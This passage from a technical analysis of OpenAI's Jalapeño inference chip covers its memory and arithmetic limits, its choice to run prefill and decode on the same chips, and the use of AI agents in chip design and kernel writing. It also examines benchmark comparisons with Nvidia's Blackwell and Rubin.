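Prefetching also makes the chip's behavior harder to predict. OpenAI calls Jalapeño a "clear, predictable programming target", but Shan and colleagues and TechInsights consider its prefetching less predictable than software-managed transfers. These views are partly compatible, because the memory slices make the time for each request more regular and a program can explicitly wait for prefetched data. But whether data is in the cache at a given moment still depends on what the core did before. OpenAI relies on its AI models to find good prefetching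 patterns for each operation, and engineers need detailed records of the chip's activity to judge those patterns. These records were limited on A0, and Shan and colleagues say B0 improves them substantially.

Nvidia is also working to reduce these delays. On Blackwell, an operation that depended on an earlier one often had to wait for all of the earlier one to finish. According to Tom's Hardware, Rubin lets parts of the next operation start as soon as the data they need is ready. Jalapeño's advantage here may therefore be smaller against Rubin than against Blackwell, which OpenAI used in its August comparison.

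Having the host processor start each operation on the chip separately adds further delay. OpenAI's engineers avoid most of this delay by running one large program that loops on the chip.

### When arithmetic becomes the limit

The specifications also imply that Jalapeño must process about 220 tokens together before arithmetic, rather than memory bandwidth, limits its speed. Dividing 13.4 petaflops by 15.4 terabytes a second gives about 870 operations for each byte read. If each weight takes up half a byte and requires two operations per token, each byte of weights requires four operations per token, and 870 divided by four is about 220.

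The same calculation gives about 460 tokens for Rubin, which has twice as much arithmetic per byte of bandwidth as Jalapeño. Jalapeño clearly has more memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic than Rubin, which makes it better suited to decode, although OpenAI calls it "balanced". At 8 bits, Jalapeño's threshold is only about 110 tokens, because using 8 bits slows its arithmetic more than it slows reading the weights.

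In practice, decode usually remains memory-limited well beyond 220 tokens, mainly because of the KV cache. For example, a single Jalapeño chip might run a model with 100 billion 4-bit weights for 220 users, each with a half-gigabyte cache. To generate one token for each user, the chip would need 3.3 milliseconds for the arithmetic, about as long to read the weights, and another 7.1 milliseconds to read the caches. The arithmetic units would therefore be busy less than a third of the time. Adding users would not make decode arithmetic-limited, because each one adds 32 microseconds of reading but only 15 microseconds of arithmetic, excluding arithmetic on the cache itself. For this model, decode can become arithmetic-limited only if the average cache is smaller than about 230 megabytes.

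Mixture-of-experts models raise the threshold further. If each token uses 8 of 256 experts, each expert receives one token in 32 on average, so the system must process about 7,000 tokens together for each expert to receive 220. Operators can process that many by spreading the model over many chips and serving thousands of users at once, but users wait longer.

Speculative decoding works in the opposite direction. A small draft model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks the guesses in one pass. In the example on OpenAI's slides, seven draft steps and one pass of the large model yield up to eight tokens. The large model then processes eight tokens per user each time the chip reads the weights and the cache, so 28 users are enough to reach 220 tokens. The technique uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle, though some work is wasted when the large model rejects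 a guess.

### Prefill and decode on the same chips

For an 8,000-token prompt, the same 100-billion-weight model needs about 120 milliseconds of arithmetic on Jalapeño but only 3 milliseconds to read its weights. Prefill therefore leaves the expensive HBM almost idle, while decode leaves most of the arithmetic units idle. Many operators respond by running the two phases on separate pools of accelerators, which the industry calls disaggregation. One pool reads the prompts and sends the finished KV caches to the other, which generates the answers.

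Separation has two main advantages. First, the phases no longer delay each other. On a shared chip, a new prompt that takes 120 milliseconds can hold up everyone waiting for a next token, unless the operator breaks the prompt into smaller pieces. Second, each pool can have its own settings, such as how many requests it combines and how it divides the model among chips. According to Shan and colleagues, Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs gain significantly from separation even when both pools use the same type of chip.

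An operator can go further and buy different chips for each phase. Patel, Nishball and Chen (2025), in *Another Giant Leap*, argued that separating the phases reaches its full potential only with specialized hardware. They were discussing Nvidia's Rubin CPX, a prefill chip with plenty of arithmetic and cheaper memory than HBM. Nvidia has since added a decode chip, the Groq 3 LPU. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* reports that each chip has about 80 terabytes a second of bandwidth, five times Jalapeño's, but only about 500 megabytes of memory. A rack of 256 holds 128 gigabytes, so a trillion 4-bit weights would fill about four racks if they all had to be stored on these chips.

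OpenAI chose to run prefill and decode, and any draft model, on the same Jalapeño chips rather than separate them. It argues mainly that the mix of work keeps changing. Summarizing a long document in one line is mostly prefill, while solving a hard math problem is mostly decode. The mix shifts during the day, and it has changed over the years as chatbots gave way to models that reason at length and then to agents that repeatedly reread their earlier work.

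For example, an operator might divide 100 chips equally because prefill and decode need the same amount of chip time. If the mix changes so that prefill needs twice as much as decode, the 50 prefill chips are fully busy and requests start to queue, but only 25 of the decode chips have work, which leaves a quarter of the fleet idle. A single pool of 100 chips could handle a third more requests, so separation has to make the chips more than a third faster to outperform it.

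This argument is strongest against specialized hardware, since a chip built for decode is of little use for prefill. Nvidia's plans show how hard it is to predict which specialized chips will be useful. The company now lists five racks for its Vera Rubin platform, including one for Groq's decode chips but none for the CPX, which it announced only in September 2025. If both pools use identical chips, the operator can move some from one to the other as demand changes. That takes forecasting and some spare capacity, but it leaves much less hardware idle. OpenAI could later separate the phases this way on Jalapeño without changing the chip.

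Separation also requires moving the KV cache between chips. Half a gigabyte takes about 0.8 milliseconds over each Jalapeño's 600-gigabyte-a-second connection within its rack, which is negligible after a prefill of 120 milliseconds. For an agent, however, every result from a search or a program is new input, so the work may pass back and forth between the pools dozens of times in one task. Each transfer uses power, and a network fault or queue can delay the answer. Speculative decoding would suffer more if the draft model and the large model ran on different chips, because the two must exchange results every few tokens.

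Jalapeño reduces the waste of a single pool by switching off the parts that a phase does not need. OpenAI's engineers argued at Hot Chips that a separate accelerator draws power for its package, memory and network even when it has no work. Switching parts off saves electricity, but OpenAI has still paid for the HBM that sits idle during prefill. The choice therefore suits a company short of power more than one short of cash, for which prefill chips with cheaper memory could be the better purchase.

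Shan and colleagues accept most of OpenAI's reasoning but think separating the phases can still work better where demand is large, stable and predictable. OpenAI's demand is large and, with hundreds of millions of users, may follow a fairly regular daily pattern, so the company might be able to run separate pools better than most. Jalapeño led the August tests without separating the phases, even though the tests' fixed pattern of about 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out is the kind of steady workload that favors separation. That result does not settle the question, because the mix never varied and the tests therefore did not measure the flexibility that OpenAI gives as its main reason for using one pool.

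## How AI was used to design and program the chip

OpenAI used its own models to help design Jalapeño and write much of the chip's software, and it credits them with part of the project's unusual speed. How unusual that speed was depends on which date is counted as the start of the project.

### Nine months or sixteen

In June 2026 OpenAI said the chip had gone "from initial design to manufacturing tape-out in just nine months". It believes this is the fastest development cycle ever for an advanced custom chip. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out. *Inside OpenAI’s First Chip* (Lorica, 2026), an interview with Richard Ho, gives a third figure of 19 months, probably counted from the start of the Broadcom partnership.

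| Start | End | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Work with Broadcom begins, spring 2024 or earlier | Tape-out, November 2025 | 19 or more |
| First hiring, mid-2024 | Tape-out, November 2025 | About 16 |
| "Initial design", about February 2025 | Tape-out, November 2025 | 9 |
| Tape-out, November 2025 | First published test results, August 2026 | 9 |

The timelines are compatible. The longer ones include recruiting the team and deciding what kind of chip to build, while OpenAI's presumably starts when engineers began detailed design. Lorica's summary likewise says AI helped compress "parts of" the development cycle to nine months.

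OpenAI's announcements do not define "initial design", however, and a good deal of work came before February 2025. Early that year TechSpot, citing Reuters, reported that a 40-person team under Ho had been designing a chip with Broadcom and would probably send it to TSMC within months. If that chip was Jalapeño, its design was well advanced when the nine months began. The team would still have started Jalapeño with that experience if the chip was an earlier design that OpenAI dropped.

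An advanced chip typically takes 18 to 24 months to develop, and often longer, according to TechTime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved*. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* gives the same range for a leading accelerator "from concept to tape-out" and calls it fast. Because that range starts at concept, it should be compared with OpenAI's 16 months rather than its nine. By that measure, Jalapeño was two to eight months quicker than a fast project, which is still remarkable for a new team's first chip.

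The three counts to tape-out exclude manufacturing and testing. In its June announcement, OpenAI also wrote "from design to production in nine months", which is wrong if production means making chips for use. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI still had only engineering samples in late August 2026, about 18 months after February 2025.

### What the models did in the design

Engineers describe a digital circuit in code that specifies what it does in each clock cycle. Design software translates this code into standard cells, which are small ready-made logic circuits, and then places and wires them. The engineers have to verify that the circuit gives the right results and reach timing closure, the point at which every signal arrives within its clock cycle. A change that fixes the timing may enlarge the circuit or introduce a bug, so they repeat these steps many times, and each run of the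 tools can take hours.

OpenAI used AI agents in this loop. Futurum Group quotes Ho as saying in a talk that his team sets "hundreds of them" to work overnight on verification, timing closure and area. The agents read the tools' logs, look for the cause of a failure, adjust the settings and try again. Ho said this was "a lot less straightforward" than having an agent write ordinary software, and presented the agents as a way to multiply what each engineer can do. By this account, the engineers still decided what to build, and the agents took over much of the repetitive work of getting the design to meet its targets.

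OpenAI has published the most detail about the arithmetic circuits. A chip contains thousands of copies of its multipliers and adders, so a small saving in one design adds up. In August the company told Shan and colleagues that AI had cut the area of the vector units by 8 percent and the matrix engine by 10 percent. It did not specify the voltage, temperature and manufacturing conditions for these figures. In November OpenAI published a longer account, *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*. According to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news summary of it, the area saving was about 13 percent for the vector units and again 10 percent for the matrix units, and tests on the silicon confirmed the changes. The November figures cover only standard cells, which may explain the higher number for the vector units. They may also include changes made for the B0 stepping.

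One redesigned multiplier takes up about 15 percent less area and delivers its result after one clock cycle instead of two. A redesigned adder is smaller by a similar amount but still takes two cycles. The percentage saved across the whole chip is smaller. If the vector and matrix units covered 40 percent of the compute die, shrinking them by 10 percent would free 4 percent of the die, or about 34 square millimeters. OpenAI says it used the space it saved for more computing power.

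The company began this work in early 2025 with GPT-4o, a weak model by current standards. Even a weak model can help design arithmetic circuits because software can check its proposals automatically. One tool can prove that a new multiplier gives the same output as the old one for every possible input, and another can estimate the new one's area. The model can therefore be useful even if most of its proposals are bad, provided it produces enough of them.

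OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of the process, "You take components that humans have already optimized and just pour compute into it," according to Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations that would've taken humans*. He cited "massive area reductions" and weeks saved on the schedule, but did not think the models had found anything that human designers could not have. Experts who reviewed the changes recognized some from their own lists but said they would have needed another month to get to them.

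The weeks saved are a small part of the difference between nine months and the industry's 18 to 24. But Brockman was talking about optimizing circuits, and Ho's agents may have saved more time in verification, which usually takes a large share of a chip project. Ho gave no figure for the time saved there. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) also concludes from Brockman's interview that the models searched for better settings within a framework that engineers had built.

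### Writing software for the chip

Each operation in a model needs its own kernel, whether it is a matrix multiplication or the attention step, which weighs the earlier tokens. The kernel specifies which core handles which numbers, when to fetch them from memory and when the cores must wait for one another. Two kernels that give identical results can differ in speed by several times. Some kernels for Jalapeño are about 3,000 lines long, and Shan and colleagues compare writing them to writing assembly code, which controls a processor instruction by instruction.

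OpenAI writes these kernels in its own language, Gluon. Many copies of the same Gluon program run at once, each on a different part of the data. On Jalapeño, each copy runs as one long-lived thread, and the programmer appears to decide which blocks of data it processes, whereas GPU hardware usually assigns them.

Gluon's most distinctive feature is that programmers can control the layout, the rule that determines where each number is stored. A layout might put the number from row 6, column 7 of a matrix in the fifth register of a particular group of threads. One operation often leaves its results in a different layout than the next operation needs, and rearranging them takes time. Linear Layouts, OpenAI's mathematical system for describing layouts, writes the positions in binary and treats each layout as a matrix that turns one set of bits into another. Software can then calculate how to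 convert between two layouts and prove that every number ends up in the right place.

OpenAI's team also has a simulator, chilisim, that predicts a kernel's speed to within 5 percent of the measured speed. An agent can use it to discard slow versions without occupying one of the few existing chips. It cannot reliably rank versions that are nearly equal in speed. If it predicts 100 microseconds for one kernel and 97 for another, the first may actually be faster, so the final choice still requires running them on the chip. Separate checks test whether a kernel's results are correct.

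Engineers were closely involved in the early kernels. Later, a larger internal version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did more of the work by itself. In August OpenAI said its team had used Codex to get three open-weight models, which anyone can download, running at high performance on Jalapeño within two months. None had been in the original production plan. They were evidently the three models in the August tests: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's own GPT-OSS 120B.

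DeepSeek R1 was the hardest test of the agent's ability to write new kernels. The model uses a form of attention that compresses the KV cache, and OpenAI had no kernels of its own for this until it ran the benchmark. According to Shan and colleagues, Codex wrote them without help from the kernel engineers. DeepSeek had already published the method, along with code for Nvidia's GPUs, but Codex had to adapt it to a chip with a very different memory system. After the first working versions, throughput at some settings more than doubled in less than two weeks, and within eight days the team went from splitting a model over 8 chips to splitting it over 32.

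OpenAI also compared AI-written code with code by its own experts. For selected attention and mixture-of-experts blocks of GPT-OSS, the AI versions ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster. The company notes that these figures do not apply to the full model, which also spends time on other operations and communication between chips. If the selected blocks took up half the time per token, the whole model would run only 1.2 to 1.3 times faster. OpenAI chose which blocks to report and did not say how long the experts had worked on their code. A version written in a few days would be much easier to beat than one refined for months.

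### Does AI shorten chip development in general?

Shan and colleagues think Jalapeño's schedule shows that AI accelerates chip design. They also write that the speed "comes as no surprise" because OpenAI spent heavily, made pragmatic decisions and hired an excellent team. Those advantages might have produced a fast schedule even without AI.

Broadcom's contribution is another possible explanation. Futurum Group argues that the company's packaging methods and years of work on custom accelerators made the nine months possible, and that few others could do the same. It particularly emphasizes Broadcom's technology for stacking compute dies. Jalapeño has only one compute die, so that technology probably mattered less than Broadcom's experience in connecting large dies to HBM and fast networks. The broader point is still convincing, because OpenAI did not have to develop the physical side of an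 advanced accelerator from scratch.

OpenAI's work with AMD is better evidence of what the models can do, because it started from finished circuits that another company had already optimized. According to 凤凰网, the models improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14 percent in important blocks of AMD's flagship GPU. OpenAI says this amounted to about a year of normal progress in less than five months. AMD has included some of the changes in chips it recently sent for manufacture, which suggests it trusts them. But 14 percent is the best result for individual blocks, and a whole GPU would gain less. The work also did not test how quickly AI could help complete a new design.

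OpenAI ran a more controlled test on two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex, scoring 9,881 attempts by five models. With similar budgets of about 112,000 tokens per attempt, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra at making PicoRV32 faster. Only the model changed between these runs, so money and staff cannot explain the difference. The models scored even higher when they designed a processor from a written specification, but in that task they could leave out features such as performance counters. devtake's *An AI agent built a working RISC-V CPU from a 219-word prompt* describes a similar result from the start-up Verkor, whose agent took 12 hours to produce a complete layout for a processor with roughly the performance of a budget Intel chip from 2010. These processors are tiny compared with Jalapeño, and Verkor's agent designed its processor for a simulated manufacturing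 process.

Futurum Group suggests watching whether OpenAI finishes its second chip faster than its first. A faster second chip would be weak evidence that AI sped up the work, because even without AI the team would have more experience and could reuse parts of the first chip. A better test would randomly divide the blocks of one chip between engineers with AI agents and engineers with only conventional tools. Both groups would have the same budget, access to Broadcom's designs, and targets for speed, power and area. The hours each group needed to finish its blocks would show how much AI contributed.

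Even a large saving in hours might not bring tape-out forward much. If the packaging design takes nine months and the circuits take eight, halving the circuit time does not change the date. The company would need to repeat the comparison with whole chips, for example among Broadcom's customers, to measure the effect on the schedule.

### Nvidia's software advantage

Investors often call CUDA Nvidia's "moat" because customers won't switch to a rival chip until it has good kernels, and Nvidia and its users have spent almost two decades writing theirs. If an agent can write equally good kernels for a new chip in weeks, this head start is worth much less. Shan and colleagues say the moat is "potentially dead". They add that if Jalapeño succeeds, chip companies may no longer need to perfect compilers and programming systems that make their chips easy for people to use.

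They also point to Nvidia's Rubin, which taped out a month before Jalapeño but had only a few early results by August. Nvidia had not let them benchmark it in the same way, which they take as a sign that its software was immature. That inference is weak because companies have many reasons to control when outsiders publish tests, and Nvidia was already starting to ship Rubin systems to customers while OpenAI had only engineering samples.

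Jalapeño shows that a leading AI company can now run inference on its own chip without CUDA, but OpenAI was unusually well placed to do this. It had to write new kernels for Jalapeño, but Gluon builds on Triton, a GPU programming language that OpenAI released in 2021. OpenAI also controls the models and the program that serves them, and it has to support only its own use. Nvidia's customers range from hospitals to car makers, and they need software for training, simulation and many other tasks. Most could not assign a team of kernel engineers and a large supply of AI agents to a new chip.

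AI also reduces the work of writing kernels for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's engineers and customers can use the same coding agents, which can learn from far more published CUDA code than code for any new accelerator. Nvidia could therefore keep some of its lead in speed even if switching became easier. It would lose the most business from the few very large buyers that can commission their own chips, but those buyers account for a large share of its sales.

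AMD's GPUs offer a way to separate the effect of AI from OpenAI's particular strengths, because anyone can buy them and weaker software has long held them back. If coding agents make CUDA replaceable, ordinary customers using those agents should be able to get new models running on AMD's chips about as quickly and efficiently as on Nvidia's. If only OpenAI and a few similar companies can do this, their engineers and their control over their own models probably matter more.

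## Measured speed and efficiency

OpenAI published Jalapeño's first test results on 25 August 2026, the day its engineers presented the design at Hot Chips. Jalapeño processed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems and returned a single answer up to 3.6 times faster. OpenAI chose the tests, which used short requests and did not include Rubin, the Nvidia generation that Jalapeño will compete with in data centers.

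### How OpenAI ran the tests

OpenAI used InferenceX, SemiAnalysis' public benchmark of how well a complete system serves a model. Each run fixes the number of simultaneous users and records the number of tokens each user receives per second, which *About InferenceX* calls interactivity, and the total number of tokens the system processes per second. Repeating the run with more users, or with the model split over a different number of chips, produces a curve from fast service for a few users to slow service for many. OpenAI says Jalapeño is on the "Pareto frontier", meaning that no system in the comparison beats it on one speed without losing on the other.

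OpenAI tested GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek R1, which has about 670 billion weights, and Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion. Prompts had about 8,000 tokens and answers about 1,000, a setting known as 8k/1k. Neither side used speculative decoding in OpenAI's comparison. All the Jalapeño runs used A0 engineering samples.

Shan and colleagues watched InferenceX runs in OpenAI's laboratory but did not run the full suite, and OpenAI supplied all the numbers. Anyone with the same hardware can normally repeat an InferenceX test, because SemiAnalysis publishes the scripts and logs, but outsiders can't buy a Jalapeño. TNW's *OpenAI’s Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* cautions that "these are still OpenAI's numbers". The laboratory visit makes it very unlikely that the chip is slower than OpenAI says on these tests, but OpenAI chose which tests to run and publish.

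A chip can also gain speed by calculating less precisely. Shan and colleagues therefore checked the models' scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and found them on par with those on Nvidia's chips. GSM8K is easy for current models, so this check could miss a small loss of accuracy on harder work.

### The results

The table gives OpenAI's figures, with Jalapeño first in each pair. GB200 and its successor GB300 both belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Throughput counts both prompt and answer tokens, and about eight of every nine are prompt tokens.

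| | GPT-OSS 120B | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia system | GB200 | GB300 | GB300 |
| Peak tokens per second per kilowatt | 85,448 vs 44,960 (1.9 times) | 19,641 vs 11,781 (1.7 times) | 18,195 vs 11,862 (1.5 times) |
| Lowest end-to-end latency | 1.03 vs 1.80 s (1.7 times lower) | 1.65 vs 5.99 s (3.6 times lower) | 1.56 vs 5.31 s (3.4 times lower) |
| Shortest time between tokens | 0.69 vs 1.87 ms | 1.43 vs 5.90 ms | 1.44 vs 5.48 ms |
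| Fastest speed for one user, tokens per second | 1,459 vs 535 | 700 vs 169 | 694 vs 182 |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt at the Nvidia system's fastest speed | 22,935 vs 427 (54 times) | 12,258 vs 118 (104 times) | 6,744 vs 120 (56 times) |

End-to-end latency, the time from sending a request to receiving the last token, is mostly decode time. On DeepSeek R1, decoding 1,000 tokens at 1.43 milliseconds each takes 1.43 seconds of the 1.65-second total.

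The largest efficiency gain, on GPT-OSS, is against the older GB200, and TechRadar notes that OpenAI published no GB300 result for that model. OpenAI says Jalapeño's advantage grew on the company's own frontier models, but it gave no figures. The closest thing to a public result on such a model is a laboratory demonstration that Shan and colleagues describe, in which an internal model behind the coding agent Codex produced a token every 1.2 milliseconds, or about 830 a second.

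### Output per chip

OpenAI reports throughput per kilowatt, which TechRadar considers a flattering choice. Multiplying this figure by each chip's rated power gives throughput per chip. On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño produces 19,641 tokens per second per kilowatt and is rated at 0.7 kilowatts, so each chip produces about 13,700 tokens per second. GB300 produces 11,781 tokens per second per kilowatt at 1.4 kilowatts, or about 16,500 per chip, which is 20 percent more. On Kimi K2.5, GB300 leads by 30 percent, with 16,600 tokens per second per chip to Jalapeño's 12,700. Jalapeño leads per chip only on GPT-OSS, where it is 11 percent ahead of GB200.

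OpenAI needs 1.2 Jalapeño chips to match one GB300 on DeepSeek R1. Together they are rated at 840 watts, compared with 1,400 for the GB300. Output per watt is the right measure for a company that has run out of electricity, as Shan and colleagues say OpenAI has. Output per chip matters more when deciding how many packages to buy, although a GB300 contains two large compute dies and a Jalapeño only one.

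The efficiency gain at peak throughput seems to come more from Jalapeño's lower power than from better use of its arithmetic units. DeepSeek R1 uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token, which takes about 74 billion operations. At 13,700 tokens per second, Jalapeño performs about 1 quadrillion operations per second, or 8 percent of its rated 4-bit peak. GB300, which Tom's Hardware lists at 15 petaflops without sparsity, also reaches about 8 percent. This estimate leaves out part of the attention step, and some operations probably run at higher precision, where the peak is lower. But it suggests that both chips use a similarly small share of their arithmetic capacity.

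Jalapeño's rated arithmetic per watt is about 1.8 times GB300's, close to the measured gains of 1.5 and 1.7 times. Some of that advantage comes from a newer manufacturing process, since Nvidia's Blackwell chips use an older TSMC process. The low latency that OpenAI's engineers designed for matters much more when the system has few users.

### The 104-fold lead

OpenAI reports that its chip delivered 104 times GB300's throughput per kilowatt on DeepSeek R1 at 169 tokens per second per user, the fastest speed GB300 reached in these tests. At that speed, GB300 processed 118 tokens per second per kilowatt, or 165 per chip. Only about one in nine of those tokens was part of an answer, so each chip produced about 18 answer tokens per second. The user received 169 per second, so eight or nine GPUs must have been serving one person. Shan and colleagues say that GB200 also served a single user at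 the corresponding point on GPT-OSS.

Jalapeño can give one user 700 tokens per second, so it can serve many users at once when each gets 169. At that speed, it processes 12,258 tokens per second per kilowatt, or about 8,600 per chip. Roughly 950 of those are answer tokens, enough for five or six users per chip. The 104-fold figure therefore compares a heavily loaded system with one serving almost no users.

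The chip's lead is much smaller at ordinary speeds. On Kimi K2.5, it was 1.5-fold when each system ran at its peak throughput. Shan and colleagues estimated a lead of more than ninefold over the next best chip at 100 tokens per second per user. OpenAI put the lead at 56-fold at 182 tokens per second per user, the GB300's limit.

Operators who wanted 169 tokens per second from a GB300 would also use speculative decoding. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* gives a cost of $0.14 per million tokens for a GB300 at 167 tokens per second per user, assuming the chip costs $2.31 an hour. These costs imply that each chip processes about 4,600 tokens per second, 28 times as many as in OpenAI's comparison. The figures almost certainly include speculative decoding, because the same page lists a GB300 result at 240 tokens per second per user. Compared with a GB300 at 4,600 tokens per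 second, Jalapeño's lead per kilowatt is about 3.7-fold, which is still large, especially since Jalapeño did not use speculative decoding.

### What limits the speed for one user

To produce one token for one user, a system must at least read the weights that the token uses. For DeepSeek R1, these are 37 billion weights at 4 bits each, which occupy 18.5 gigabytes. Eight Jalapeño chips can together read 123 terabytes per second, so reading the weights takes them 0.15 milliseconds, and it takes 32 chips 0.04 milliseconds. OpenAI ran the model on both 8 and 32 chips and did not specify which produced its record of 1.43 milliseconds between tokens. Reading the weights accounts for about a tenth of that time with 8 chips and less than 3 percent with 32.

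Reading the KV cache adds little time. DeepSeek R1 compresses it to about 70 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision, or 0.6 gigabytes for 8,000 tokens. Even if every chip read the whole cache, that would take only 0.04 milliseconds. Some weights may need more than 4 bits, but doubling the size of every weight would still leave over three quarters of the time unexplained.

Most of the remaining time probably consists of the fixed delays that build up as a model works through its layers. If these delays dominate, the time per token should depend on the number of layers more than on the number of weights, and it does:

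| | Weights used per token | Layers | Memory limit on 8 chips | Measured time per token | Measured time per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 5 billion | 36 | 0.02 ms | 0.69 ms | 19 microseconds |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | 61 | 0.15 ms | 1.43 ms | 23 microseconds |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32 billion | 61 | 0.13 ms | 1.44 ms | 24 microseconds |

GPT-OSS uses only a seventh as many weights per token as DeepSeek R1 but takes almost half as long.

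GB300 loses even more time to delays. Eight of these GPUs can read 64 terabytes per second, so they need at least 0.29 milliseconds per token for DeepSeek R1, but OpenAI reports 5.90 milliseconds. Jalapeño's faster memory accounts for at most 0.14 milliseconds of the 4.47-millisecond difference between the two systems, so its speed advantage for a single user must come almost entirely from shorter delays.

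Some of the GPU's delay comes from software, which Nvidia's customers can replace. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes TileRT, a program that runs all of decode as one continuous operation on the GPU. On a single server of Nvidia's B200 chips, it generated up to 500 tokens per second for one user with GLM-5, a 744-billion-weight model. That was about three times as fast as GB300 with conventional software. The test used a different model at 8-bit precision and may have included speculative decoding, so its result is not directly comparable with Jalapeño's 700 tokens per second. Still, it suggests that better software could remove much of the fourfold gap in OpenAI's results.

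Jalapeño could also generate tokens faster with speculative decoding. For example, if each pass through the layers produced three tokens and drafting them added half a millisecond, the user would receive about 1,550 tokens per second instead of 700. Adding chips would help very little, because reading the weights already takes so little of the time.

### Rated and measured power

OpenAI calculated throughput per kilowatt from the manufacturers' power ratings, although Jalapeño drew no more than 550 of its rated 700 watts in the tests. Using the power it actually drew would raise Jalapeño's throughput per kilowatt by at least 27 percent. But OpenAI did not publish the power that GB300 drew, which may also have been below its rating.

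Uncertainty about the chips' actual power draw is probably too small to reverse Jalapeño's lead in peak throughput per kilowatt. On DeepSeek R1, if Jalapeño drew its full 700 watts, GB300 would have to draw only 840 watts, or 60 percent of its rating, to match it. If Jalapeño drew 550 watts, GB300 would have to draw only 660. SemiAnalysis collects chip power readings in ordinary InferenceX runs, so OpenAI could resolve the uncertainty by publishing readings for both chips.

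Power ratings are a reasonable basis for planning because operators usually reserve enough electricity to run each chip at its full rating. A chip that draws less than its rating reduces the electricity bill, but the operator can fit more chips into the same site only by enforcing a lower power limit.

Chip ratings also leave out host processors, network switches and cooling. Shan and colleagues included these by estimating the total power each system needs from the grid. Even with speculative decoding on the other chips, they found Jalapeño ahead of Blackwell per megawatt in "almost all scenarios".

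### Short requests and agent sessions

Each test request was independent, with a short prompt and one answer. A coding agent sends dozens or hundreds of requests in one session, each repeating the conversation so far and adding a little. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced a benchmark for this kind of work the day before OpenAI published its results. The benchmark replays the pattern of real sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, including the pauses while tools run. In the runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median prompt had 88,000 tokens and one in ten had more than 272,000, while the median answer had 413.

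More than 95 percent of the prompt text in such sessions can come from an existing KV cache. The system has to keep that cache during pauses, move it to cheaper memory when the HBM fills up, and send the next request to chips that can reach it. If it fails to do this, the chips have to process the whole prompt again. On one GB200 setup, only 28.8 percent of the prompt text came from the cache, although 96 percent was theoretically available.

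A chip that is fast at 8k/1k may therefore do badly with agents. Quilici and colleagues report that AMD's MI355X handled short requests to the large model Kimi K3 on the day of its release. The standard open-source software was unusable for long sessions on that chip for the first week.

Jalapeño's specifications suit agents fairly well. DeepSeek R1's cache grows from 0.6 to about 6 gigabytes per conversation at 88,000 tokens, so memory size and bandwidth become more important. Jalapeño has a quarter less memory per chip than GB300, but 50 percent more memory and almost four times the bandwidth per rated kilowatt. Its short delays also help. An agent that generates 50,000 tokens in sequence would need 71 seconds at Jalapeño's fastest DeepSeek speed and almost five minutes at GB300's, excluding time spent on prompts and tools.

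The software that stores caches and directs requests has not been publicly tested on Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues had seen no AgentX results for the chip, and they prefer AgentX to 8k/1k for comparing hardware. They note that the three models are no longer the leading open ones. Nvidia and AMD have published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion. Larger and newer models are harder to get running on a new chip.

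### Jalapeño against Rubin

Shan and colleagues call the comparison with Blackwell "somewhat incomplete and unfair", because Rubin also uses HBM4 and was already starting to reach customers in August. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not tested Jalapeño against Rubin, according to TNW.

The best Rubin figures at the time came from CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia's chips. In July it ran DeepSeek R1 on an engineering sample of a Rubin rack and reported ten times GB200's throughput per megawatt at about 150 tokens per second per user, based on GB200 results from 2025. Ibarra and colleagues compared the same Rubin data with GB300's July 2026 performance and found that Rubin's lead was about twofold up to 100 tokens per second per user and about fourfold at 200.

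Shan and colleagues then compared CoreWeave's figures for Rubin with Jalapeño's. Both tests ran DeepSeek R1 with the 8k/1k setting, and both chips were at an early stage. Jalapeño produced more answer tokens per megawatt, even though Rubin had speculative decoding and separate chips for prefill and decode, and Jalapeño had neither. The two chips produced about the same number of tokens per dollar, counting purchase and running costs.

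If Jalapeño leads Rubin per megawatt but only ties it per dollar, each megawatt of Jalapeño capacity must cost more to own. Jalapeño would then be the better choice for a company limited by electricity and about equal to Rubin for one limited by money. The cost comparison is less certain than the speeds because it relies on SemiAnalysis' estimates, and OpenAI has not disclosed what it pays Broadcom.

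Speculative decoding makes tokens three to five times cheaper, according to Shan and colleagues. If Jalapeño gained that much, it would move well ahead of Rubin per dollar, but it may gain less than Rubin on a busy system. Jalapeño can do about half as much arithmetic as Rubin for each byte it can read from memory, so fewer users would be enough to use up the spare capacity it needs to check guessed tokens.

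Jalapeño's lead over Rubin per megawatt may also be narrow at some speeds. Near 170 tokens per second per user, Jalapeño had about 3.7 times the throughput of a GB300 with speculative decoding, per kilowatt of rated chip power. Rubin's lead over the GB300 was similar, about fourfold, at 200 tokens per second per user. These ratios can't show which chip is ahead because they use different measures of power, but they don't suggest a large gap.

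Jalapeño's advantage is clearer for a single user. CoreWeave's results for Rubin extend to 350 tokens per second per user with speculative decoding, half the speed Jalapeño reached without it. Rubin's extra bandwidth does little to reduce the fixed delays that dominate at these speeds, though better software may reduce them.

CoreWeave and OpenAI each produced their own figures, and Ibarra and colleagues had not independently verified CoreWeave's. Both chips were improving quickly, so the comparison applies to the summer of 2026 and may not hold for the systems that OpenAI installs in 2027.

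### Newer results

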